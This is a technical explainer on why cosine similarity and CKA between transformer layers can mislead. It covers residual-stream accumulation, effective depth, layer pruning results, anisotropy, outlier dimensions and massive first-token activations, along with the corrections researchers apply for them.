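Imagine a model in which every layer writes something new. All updates have the same length $s$, and no update correlates with any other. If we leave out the starting vector, the state after layer $l$ is the sum of the first $l$ updates. Uncorrelated updates are at right angles on average, so this sum has a length of about $\sqrt{l}\,s$. Its dot product with the state after a later layer $m$ comes only from the $l$ updates that both sums contain. The expected cosine is therefore about

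$$\frac{l\,s^2}{\sqrt{l}\,s\cdot\sqrt{m}\,s}=\sqrt{\frac{l}{m}}$$

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, derive the matching result for CKA. They also assume that all updates have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how an update's coordinates vary together across inputs. The covariance between the two states is then $l\Sigma$, again from the shared updates, and the states' own covariances are $l\Sigma$ and $m\Sigma$:

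$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_l,h_m)=\frac{\|l\Sigma\|_F^2}{\|l\Sigma\|_F\,\|m\Sigma\|_F}=\frac{l}{m}$$

| Layers compared | CKA | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 31 and 32 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 32 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Layer 32 adds an update as long as layer 2's, but the cosine similarity with the previous layer is 0.98 at layer 32, compared with 0.71 at layer 2. By layer 31 the sum of the updates is 5.6 times as long as a single update, so a new update at right angles to it turns it by only 10 degrees. If layer 32 were the layer that added "Paris", a plot of consecutive cosines would hardly show it.

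*Deja Vu* (2023) compared the input and output of each attention or feed-forward part in OPT, an older family of models from Meta. The cosine between them was close to 0, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. But the input was much longer than the output, so their sum pointed in almost the same direction as the input, with a cosine close to 1.

Most current models also use a design called pre-norm, in which each attention or feed-forward part receives a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard length. Csordás and colleagues explain that, at the start of training, the outputs of these parts therefore all have the same expected length, while the stream grows from layer to layer. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but most developers use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes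 that the growth of the stream biases models toward weak contributions from late layers. The high similarity between late layers is therefore at least partly real, because a late layer changes the direction of its successors' input less than an early layer does, even if its update carries just as much information.

### Why residual connections keep the axes in place

Comparing layers by cosine only makes sense if a direction means roughly the same thing at both depths, and the running sum largely ensures this for nearby layers. Gahtan and colleagues measured an average update 0.37 times as long as the stream in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 times as long in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Updates of this size can turn the stream by at most 22 degrees in the first model and 10 degrees in the second, far short of the 90-degree rotation that would make cosine useless. Small turns can still add up over dozens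 of layers, so a low cosine between distant layers is harder to interpret than a high one between neighbours.

*Tracing Representation Progression* compared two nine-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, one with residual connections and one without. It applied the final classifier to every layer and compared the accuracy at each layer with that layer's similarity to the last layer. In the network without residual connections, CKA did not follow accuracy, which suggests that the features rotated between layers and that CKA did not detect the rotation. In the network with residual connections, CKA and cosine similarity both followed accuracy.

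These were small networks without attention, and the result doesn't carry over to every transformer. In two of the table-prediction models that Gong and colleagues studied, CKA and cosine similarity gave conflicting results, even though the layers share a residual stream.

*Tracing Representation Progression* also proves that if a hidden state moves in a straight line from the first layer to the last, its cosine with the last layer rises at every step. The cosine also rises for the uncorrelated sum, since $\sqrt{l/L}$ grows with $l$ in a model of $L$ layers. We should therefore expect a steady approach to the final layer from very different kinds of computation, though some researchers read it as growing certainty.

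### How real models compare with pure addition

Gahtan and colleagues use the idealised sum as a yardstick for real models. They calculate CKA for every pair of layers and condense the results into a number they call effective depth:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(h_l,h_m)}$$

Effective depth is 1 divided by the average CKA over the $L\times L$ table of layer pairs, including each layer paired with itself. Gahtan and colleagues write it as a weighted sum over the distances between layers, which gives the same value. Effective depth would be $L$ if the layers had nothing in common and 1 if they were all identical.

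For the idealised sum, effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so it is always below 2. This matters for interpreting the results, because a 32-layer model can write something new at every layer and still have an effective depth of 1.94.

The study ran 10,000 passages of web text through each of sixteen open models and averaged the vectors over tokens. Fifteen models fell 21 to 44% below the reference value. The table shows seven of the sixteen.

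| Model | Layers | Average CKA of neighbouring layers | Effective depth | Gap below reference | Gap with all token vectors scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.954 | 1.42 | 26% | 42% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.988 | 1.15 | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.964 | 1.47 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.973 | 1.54 | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 0.974 | 1.15 | 41% | 44% |
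| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.973 | 1.34 | 32% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 0.910 | 2.30 | −18% | 34% |

In the idealised sum with 32 layers, neighbouring layers would have an average CKA of 0.90. Addition alone would therefore account for most of Llama's 0.964, and only the remainder needs another explanation.

To explain the gap, Gahtan and colleagues made the reference more realistic in steps. They first replaced the equal update sizes with each model's measured sizes, then added its starting vector. The effective depth of all sixteen models was still 17 to 77% below the reference. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the reference dropped below the real effective depth for every model, so this similarity is more than enough to explain the gap.

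The gap alone could not have shown that the updates are correlated. If the updates were completely uncorrelated but each layer wrote into its own separate set of directions, CKA between layers $l$ and $m$ would be $\sqrt{l/m}$ instead of $l/m$, and a 32-layer model would have an effective depth of about 1.46, almost exactly Llama's value. The evidence for correlation comes from measuring the updates themselves. In the six models for which the study reports this, consecutive updates had an average CKA of 0.60 to 0.85. The layers may still write different vectors, since CKA ignores rotation.

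Gemma's position above the reference comes largely from a few extreme vectors. The first token often has a massive activation, and in Llama-3.1-8B its vector reaches 310 times the typical length, so it can dominate an average over tokens. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length and repeated the measurement, all sixteen models fell below the reference, by 30 to 45%. When they used only the second token's vector, fifteen of the sixteen fell below it. Much of the apparent difference between model families in the default results therefore comes from how they represent the first token.

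High similarity doesn't require training either. With random weights, the same models had nearly the same ratio of effective depth to number of layers, differing by at most 0.018. The difference can still matter in absolute terms. Llama-3.1-8B had an effective depth of about 1.1 with random weights and 1.5 after training, so training made its layers somewhat more distinct. In the smaller Qwen3.5 models, training made the layers more alike.

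There is also some causal evidence. Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and weakened the residual connection by multiplying the carried-over stream by a factor below 1 at each addition. A factor of 0.75 left effective depth at about 1.1. A factor of 0.25 raised it to 3.2, but the model then learned only how often each character occurs. This is modest evidence, with only two or three runs per setting, but it suggests that a strong residual connection both causes the similarity and makes training work. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) instead replaces the single stream with several parallel ones. The angle between layers shrank with depth in its ordinary pre-norm model, while in the new design the streams changed sharply in different places.

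Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low effective depth does not mean most layers go unused. An effective depth of 1.15 for a 32-layer model means that its accumulated states have an average CKA of 0.87, and it does not measure how many layers the model could do without.

### Comparing updates instead of states

Subtracting each layer's state from the next isolates the update between them, and this can change the results substantially. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) found that a linear map could predict one layer's states almost perfectly from the previous layer's, but that the relationship became much less linear once the previous state was subtracted.

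Csordás and colleagues measured each update's length relative to the stream and its cosine with the stream. A cosine near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative cosine suggests that it erases something already there, and a positive cosine suggests that it strengthens what is there. They caution that this reading is approximate, because models probably store many features in overlapping directions and an update that both erases and adds will show only the erasing.

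On ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, the updates of Llama 3.1 70B stayed fairly large relative to the stream through the first half of the layers, shrank sharply around the middle and grew again in the last few layers. The cosine between each update and the stream began near zero, was briefly positive and then was mostly negative until the middle, where it turned positive, so the later layers appear to reinforce what the stream already contains. The plain cosine between neighbouring layers is high throughout and shows none of this structure.

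Csordás and colleagues tested whether the small late updates matter by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much each later layer's update changed. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still count. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the late layers affected the model's output about as much as the early ones did.

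A second version of the test explains this combination. The researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping most layers in the second half had almost no effect. For example, when the model completes "The capital of France is", skipping a late layer at "France" would barely affect the prediction of "Paris", though skipping it at "is" might. The logit lens results were consistent with this, as the top five words began to match the final ones at about the depth where these effects faded. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly adjusts the current prediction and computes few results for later use.

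This changes how a flat similarity curve should be read. Two late layers can look nearly identical and both be necessary for the answer.

Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved similarly to the 70B model. So did Qwen 3 8B and 14B in the skipping test, though the effect was weaker. Qwen 3 32B was an exception and used all its layers. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and information from earlier tokens came together only around layer 40 of 64.

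Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They use "effective depth" to mean a position in the stack, defined in one version as the layer where the cosine between update and stream turns from negative to positive. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, this was layer 46, or 73% of the way up. Gahtan and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity, so the effective depth of 1.34 they report for another 64-layer Qwen model is not comparable.

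Hu and colleagues found that the turning point stayed at roughly the same relative depth as models grew. It did not move consistently deeper for harder problems or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. But its exact location depends on the definition. For the same model and task, two alternative definitions based on the logit lens put it at 91% and 94% of the model's depth. For a small reasoning model, one of these definitions put it at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single layer estimate.

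### What deleting layers adds

Similarity scores have one very practical use, which is to choose layers to delete so that a model runs faster. This is called layer pruning, and it doubles as an intervention. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its block influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine between the layer's input and output:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_{l-1},h_l)\big]$$

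Men and colleagues delete the layers with the lowest scores. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, only from 55.0 to 52.2. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) measured the angle between the hidden states before and after whole blocks of layers in seven models. The smallest angles were among the deeper blocks, but blocks that included the final layer had some of the largest, so the paper recommends never deleting the final layer. Men and colleagues likewise found that deleting the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.60 to 13.37.

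Addition alone would produce much of this ranking. In the idealised sum, block influence is 0.29 for layer 2 and 0.016 for layer 32, although both layers add the same amount. Choosing layers to delete by block influence still works fairly well in practice, perhaps because deleting a layer that barely changes the stream's direction leaves the next layer with an input close to what it normally receives. When Gahtan and colleagues skipped the two layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the lowest block influence, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8. When they instead chose two layers by their effect on effective depth, perplexity rose to 662, so a summary of the whole model seems to be a poor guide to individual layers. Even with block influence, skipping eight of the 32 layers raised perplexity to 56.

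CKA can also lead to deleting the wrong layer. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared it with a direct test of whether layers are interchangeable, which swaps the weights of two layers and measures how much the model's predictions change. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer selected by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer selected by the swap test. With three layers deleted, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%. Similar hidden states before and after a layer don't imply that another layer could replace it.

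The larger problem is that the result of pruning depends on the choice of test. When Men and colleagues removed about 27% of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its summarization score fell from 19.4 to 0.67. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and found that different ways of scoring the same MMLU questions can lead to opposite conclusions. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, but deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the model had to generate its answer.

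Removing layers harms reasoning most. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers of several models and then retrained them on answers from the original models. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 91% of its performance on multiple-choice tests. Its score on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and even full retraining on that benchmark's own training problems raised it only to 51.5%. Deleting a single layer near the middle damaged simple arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, even though the model had to produce only the first token of the answer, so the failure wasn't only due to losing track during a long solution.

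Which layers look redundant also depends on the objective researchers use to select them. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen in which the pattern changed substantially with the objective. This makes it hard to treat redundancy as a fixed property of a layer.

For factual knowledge, *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) provides the most relevant test, using questions that a model could initially answer both in its own words and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model often still chose the right answer but could no longer produce it. For example, a pruned model might pick Paris from a list of four cities but fail to complete "The capital of France is". The deleted parts would seem irrelevant to the fact if we tested only with multiple choice, and essential if we tested only with free completion. Since the model can still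 recognise Paris, pruning has not entirely erased the fact, and the failed completion cannot show that the model stored it in the deleted parts.

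## How do anisotropy, outlier dimensions and extreme tokens distort the scores?

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in three early language models. The average was well above 0 in almost every layer, although words picked at random usually have little to do with each other and would be expected to score near 0. In GPT-2, a 12-layer text generator, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply. In the last layer, almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

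This tendency is anisotropy. The usual measure of it is the expected cosine between the hidden states of random tokens $x$ and $y$ at layer $\ell$:

$$A_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\cos(h_\ell(x),h_\ell(y))\big]$$

A cosine between two vectors should be compared with the layer's anisotropy, the average cosine between random words in that layer. Suppose the vectors for "capital" in two different sentences have a cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the context has hardly changed the word's vector. If random words average 0.99, the two uses of "capital" are less alike than random words usually are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's anisotropy from its scores. The adjusted similarity between uses of the same word fell with depth in all three models and was lowest in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that late layers give each word a vector highly specific to its context.

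Subtracting one number from every score works only if anisotropy raises all the scores by about the same amount. Whether it does depends on where the anisotropy comes from.

### Four patterns that raise similarity

At least four patterns in the hidden states can make unrelated things look alike:

- A shared mean direction: every hidden state in a layer is the sum of one common vector and a smaller part specific to the token. The common vector may be spread over all the coordinates.
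- An outlier dimension: one coordinate has values far larger or more variable than the rest across most tokens.
- A massive activation: a few coordinates take extreme values, but only at a few tokens. In "The capital of France is", this would typically happen at "The", or at the marker in front of it if the model adds one.
- Dominant inputs: a few texts or images in a large set have such long vectors that they account for most of the variance in the matrix.

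An outlier dimension that is large and positive for every token also gives all the tokens a shared direction, but tokens can share a direction without one. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) measured anisotropy by comparing random sentences, using vectors averaged over tokens. In the last layer of XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, the anisotropy was 0.99, and a single coordinate, number 588, contributed 0.89 of it. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, the anisotropy was 0.61, and seven outlier dimensions together contributed only about 0.10. The rest was spread over hundreds of ordinary coordinates.

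### How one coordinate can determine the cosine

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine can also be split by coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i\,v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated how much each coordinate contributes on average to the cosine similarity between two tokens, using 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia. They did this for every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The hidden states in all four models have 768 coordinates, so an even split would give each coordinate 0.13% of the total. In two older models that give each word a single fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than about 10%. In late layers of the four newer models, some coordinates contributed much more.

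| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from the top coordinate | $r^2$ after removing that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |

For the last column, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate, recomputed all the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained 4.6% of it, so the other 767 coordinates had almost no influence on which pairs of tokens looked similar.

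In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate contributed 76% of the anisotropy, but cosines computed without it still explained 82% of the variation in the original cosines. A coordinate can therefore raise the average cosine without changing the ranking much. A large and nearly constant coordinate raises every cosine by a similar amount, while a highly variable one also changes which pairs score highest. Removing three coordinates from the same layer lowered the explained variation to 23.2%, so coordinates other than the top one accounted for much of it.

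XLNet's last layer is extreme enough to work out by hand. One coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose the large coordinate were exactly 180 for every token. It would add $180^2=32{,}400$ to the dot product of any two tokens. The other coordinates of two unrelated tokens would add almost nothing to the dot product, and about $767\times0.77^2\approx455$ to the squared length of each vector. The cosine would then be

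$$\frac{32{,}400}{32{,}400+455}\approx0.99$$

Even if the two tokens had exactly opposite values in the other 767 coordinates, their cosine would still be 0.97. Everything those coordinates encode, including any information about Paris, could therefore change the score only within the range from 0.97 to 1.

The measured anisotropy of this layer is lower, at 0.884, because the large coordinate varies between tokens. A token with a value of 20 there instead of 180 would have a cosine of about 0.68 with a typical token. The cosine in this layer therefore mostly measures that one coordinate.

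These results overturn part of Ethayarajh's conclusion. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, anisotropy was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models, and uses of the same word remained much more similar to each other than random tokens were at every depth. The apparent loss of word identity in GPT-2's last layer came from a few coordinates. Subtracting the average cosine couldn't have corrected this, because those coordinates also changed the differences between pairs.

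Euclidean distance has the same weakness when a few coordinates account for most of the variance. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the original distances.

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine had very little effect. The mismatch was weaker in BERT, and outlier dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary coordinates did. Still, the results show that a coordinate's share of the cosine is a bad estimate of its importance to the output, at least near the end of these models.

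Many of the outlier dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 for tokens elsewhere. Later work on larger models explained why the first token is so unusual.

### How massive activations arise and persist

In current text generators, the first token's vector usually enters the model with an ordinary length and becomes enormous within a few layers. Three papers from 2026 trace how this happens.

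Under causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, so the attention part applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that this map moves the vector of almost any first token toward one direction. They put each token in the vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations. The few exceptions were mostly rare characters whose starting vectors had hardly changed during training. The tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text.

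Next, an early feed-forward part amplifies the first token's vector. In Qwen3-4B this happens in layer 7, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The normalisation step before the feed-forward part scales up the first token much more than the others, and the feed-forward part then increases the difference. The token's values grow several hundredfold within that layer.

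Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger to one coordinate of the input to that feed-forward part. In one random five-token sequence given to Llama-3.2-1B, this coordinate was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. The resulting massive activations in this model reach about 400. When Mao and colleagues fed random numbers into the feed-forward part, putting the largest number in the trigger coordinate produced massive activations, but putting it in either of two other coordinates did not. They found a trigger coordinate in all six models they examined, at a different position in each.

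The output becomes so large because this type of feed-forward part multiplies two transformed copies of its input, so the output grows with the square of the trigger value. For a large value $x$ in the trigger coordinate, the output is approximately

$$y(x)\approx x^2\,y^*$$

where the vector $y^*$ depends only on the model's weights. In the models that Mao and colleagues studied, one to three columns of the output weight matrix account for most of $y^*$, and those columns are themselves concentrated in a few coordinates. This explains why the same coordinates become extreme together, in nearly the same proportions, whatever the text is about. Sun and colleagues had derived a similar squared relationship by assuming that the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward part leaves its input nearly unchanged. Mao and colleagues found that this assumption was roughly true in only one of their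 six models, Llama-2-7B, and their own derivation does without it.

After that, the residual stream carries the extreme values forward almost unchanged until near the end, because the layers in between typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear in layer 2 and last until layer 31 of 32, where the feed-forward part largely cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

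For most of the model's depth, then, the first token's vector hardly changes from layer to layer or from text to text. Shi and colleagues observed this even though Qwen3-4B puts no special marker at the start of a text, so the first token was an ordinary word. Whatever the prompt was about, a similarity curve for this token would show a jump at layer 2, a long flat stretch and another jump at layer 31. A researcher could easily mistake the late jump for the point where the model recalls a fact.

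Besides the first token, full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. Keeping only the last token's vector may therefore not avoid the distortion if the texts end in punctuation.

### What an extreme token does to an average

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared words with related meanings. In the causal models, averaging the vectors over all tokens gave almost any pair of words a cosine of about 1.000, even if the words were chosen at random, because the vector of a single early token dominated the average. Leaving out the first position fixed the problem.

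Simple arithmetic gives the same result. Take two five-token prompts in a model where the first token's vector is 310 times as long as a typical one, which is the figure that Gahtan and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B. Let the first tokens point the same way and the other four vectors in each prompt have length 1 and be at right angles to everything else. The cosine between the two averages is

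$$\frac{310^2}{310^2+4}=0.99996$$

Longer texts help surprisingly little. With 500 tokens in each text, the cosine would still be 0.995.

Averaging also makes the size of the vector depend on text length. The first token contributes $310/T$ to the average for a text of $T$ tokens, which is 62 for a five-token prompt and 6.2 for a fifty-token passage. This difference in magnitude affects Euclidean distance and CKA but not cosine. Two layers could have a CKA near 1 on texts of mixed length mainly because shorter texts have larger average vectors in both layers.

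If a researcher instead gives each token its own row in the matrix, the first token has an outsized influence. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that when the first token's vector is much longer than the others, one direction must dominate the matrix. In six models, the length of this vector rose 1,000- to 10,000-fold, typically within layers 0 to 5. Entropy, which here measures how evenly the vectors spread over the available directions, dropped sharply at the same point. The changes in length and entropy had a correlation of −0.9. Much of the drop in entropy comes from the length of one vector, though it can look as if the model were compressing the text's content.

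### Why centring does not protect CKA

CKA centres each matrix, so a constant offset of 180 in one coordinate does not affect the score. Centring does much less to reduce the effect of a few inputs with extreme values.

Suppose one layer has the single-coordinate values 1, 1, −1, −1 on four prompts, and another has 1, −1, 1, −1. With only one coordinate per layer, linear CKA is the squared correlation, which is 0 here. Adding 100 to all eight numbers leaves it at 0. But adding a fifth prompt with a value of 100 in both layers raises CKA to 0.999, even though the layers are still uncorrelated on the original four prompts. If the fifth value is 10 instead, CKA is 0.91.

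Researchers first saw this effect clearly in image classifiers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, plotted CKA between all pairs of layers and found that large networks contained long runs of layers that looked nearly identical. Each run forms a bright square on the plot, which they call block structure. Within the block, a single principal component explained most of the variance and was much the same in every layer. When the researchers removed it, the block almost disappeared.

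Two years later, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same team (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the shared component to a small fraction of the images. They measured how far each image extended along the component. Most values were small, but a few were orders of magnitude above the median. The images with these extreme values had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights. Deleting the 10% of images with the largest values eliminated the block in all three training runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run deleting 1% was enough.

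The layers in the block do preserve the shared component, and the 2020 paper reports that some of them could be deleted with little loss of accuracy. But the score reflects a few images with plain backgrounds, and a reader would naturally take it to describe the whole set.

The experiments used image networks without attention, so they don't show how common dominant inputs are in studies of language models. But the CKA formula is the same, and a matrix with first tokens among its rows would contain much more extreme inputs than an image of a blue sky. Even if each prompt contributed only its last token, a few prompts ending in a line break could dominate CKA in a set of capital-city questions where the rest ended in "is".

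### Corrections and what they may destroy

Researchers usually correct for these effects by altering the saved vectors before computing a score. Each correction deals with some of the four patterns and can discard information a study needs.

Subtracting the layer's mean vector from every hidden state removes a shared direction but leaves each coordinate's variance unchanged. If XLNet's large coordinate had a standard deviation of 50, its variance would still be 2,500 after its mean of 180 was subtracted, compared with about 455 for the other 767 coordinates combined. Timkey and van Schijndel tested corrections by checking how closely the cosine between two words matched human similarity ratings in four collections of word pairs. Subtracting the mean helped considerably in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance.

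Subtracting the mean can also remove useful signal. If every prompt in a study asks for a capital, the mean includes any signal that all the prompts share, such as a prediction that a city name comes next. Subtracting a mean taken from general text instead would preserve most of that signal. Centring each layer separately also hides any shift that a layer applies to every input.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1. This was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, improving the match with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. After standardising, the last layers did about as well as the middle layers or better. Earlier studies had concluded that word representations get worse toward the end of a model, but that decline seems to have been largely an artefact of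 the measurement, at least for word meaning.

Standardising each coordinate makes noise count as much as a strong signal, as CCA does. It also erases differences in scale between coordinates, which may be part of what a layer changes. It is safer to deal with extreme tokens first, because massive activations can badly distort the standardised values. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary tokens but a value of 400 at one token in every hundred. Its overall standard deviation is then about 40, so standardising shrinks the differences among ordinary tokens to a fortieth of their size.

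Removing the top principal components can deal with dominant directions that don't line up with a single coordinate, but it requires choosing how many to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following a common rule of thumb. This generally worked, but scores from the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still matched human ratings poorly. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but no number they tried significantly improved the results for GPT-2's last layer.

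The top components may also hold what the researcher wants to measure. Hämmerl and colleagues confirmed for multilingual models Rajaee and Pilehvar's earlier finding that removing dominant directions improves sentence comparisons in an ordinary pretrained model but makes them worse in a model fine-tuned for comparing sentences. Presumably the fine-tuning had put useful information in those directions. In a set of prompts about capitals, the largest component might well separate the continents or the languages of the prompts. Deleting it because it is large would then remove information about the answers.

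Dropping the first token prevents it from dominating an average. This usually loses little information, because the token is either a start marker that is the same in every text or a real word whose vector in the middle layers is nearly the same whatever the word is. However, it leaves nothing to analyse in a one-token input and doesn't help with extreme values at full stops. Scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging handles both the first token and full stops, and Gahtan and colleagues used this to check their estimates of effective depth. But scaling discards all information in the lengths of the vectors and doesn't correct an outlier dimension that is large at every token.

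Rank-based measures do not require choosing which directions to delete. One version replaces each value in a vector with its rank and correlates the ranks, so a value of 180 counts only as the highest of 768. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, rank correlation improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 measures on 19 models and seven collections of sentence pairs. In the nine models whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, rank correlation beat cosine by an average of 0.053, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human labels. In the other ten, the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001.

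Parupudi also offers a diagnostic, the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. Models above 1% counted as concentrated, and this share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from switching away from cosine. When Parupudi removed the top directions, cosine recovered most of what it had lost in the concentrated models, and the advantage of the other measures nearly vanished. The paper acknowledges that this does not conclusively prove the cause, because the removal also deletes whatever else lies in those directions.

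Ranks discard the size of the gap between neighbouring values, so 180 and 2 end up as far apart as 0.02 and 0.01 if each pair is adjacent in the ordering. Small random changes among hundreds of coordinates near zero can therefore reorder much of the vector. Rank-based scores also depend on the axes, so rotating all the vectors changes them.

Nearest-neighbour measures rank the inputs by distance. They resist dominant inputs, because a single extreme input can affect only a few neighbour lists. They are less resistant to outlier dimensions, because a coordinate that dominates every distance also determines which inputs are neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit's results still favour these measures. Between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for untrained copies with random weights, the reverse of what one would expect. Neighbour overlap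 was 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes CKA's reversal to a few coordinates with very large values, but the comparison used only a few dozen words, and small samples can also inflate CKA.

### Are the extremes artefacts, or does the model need them?

Researchers disagree about whether a model needs its massive activations. If it does, deleting them from the data might remove part of how the model works.

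The best evidence that the extremes are a by-product of design comes from training models without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 100 billion tokens in most runs, and changed one design choice at a time. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), the largest activation and the share of attention heads with an attention sink, where the first token attracts disproportionate attention.

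| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalisation after each part | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| Each coordinate squashed separately, without normalisation | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

The largest activation fell by a factor of up to 40, but the models predicted text as well as before. Other training choices also changed the maximum. Turning off weight decay raised it to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse, while training on twice as much text halved it and improved perplexity. A very large change in the first token's vector between two checkpoints therefore may not indicate any gain or loss of knowledge. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening the training signal that flows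 through part of attention also suppressed massive activations and left attention sinks in place.

Models that already have massive activations depend on them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Mingjie Sun and colleagues in which setting even the few largest activations to zero made a trained model collapse. Something similar holds for outlier dimensions. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kovaleva and colleagues in which zeroing outlier weights in a fine-tuned BERT significantly lowered its performance. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the weights before fine-tuning, the model recovered most of the loss.

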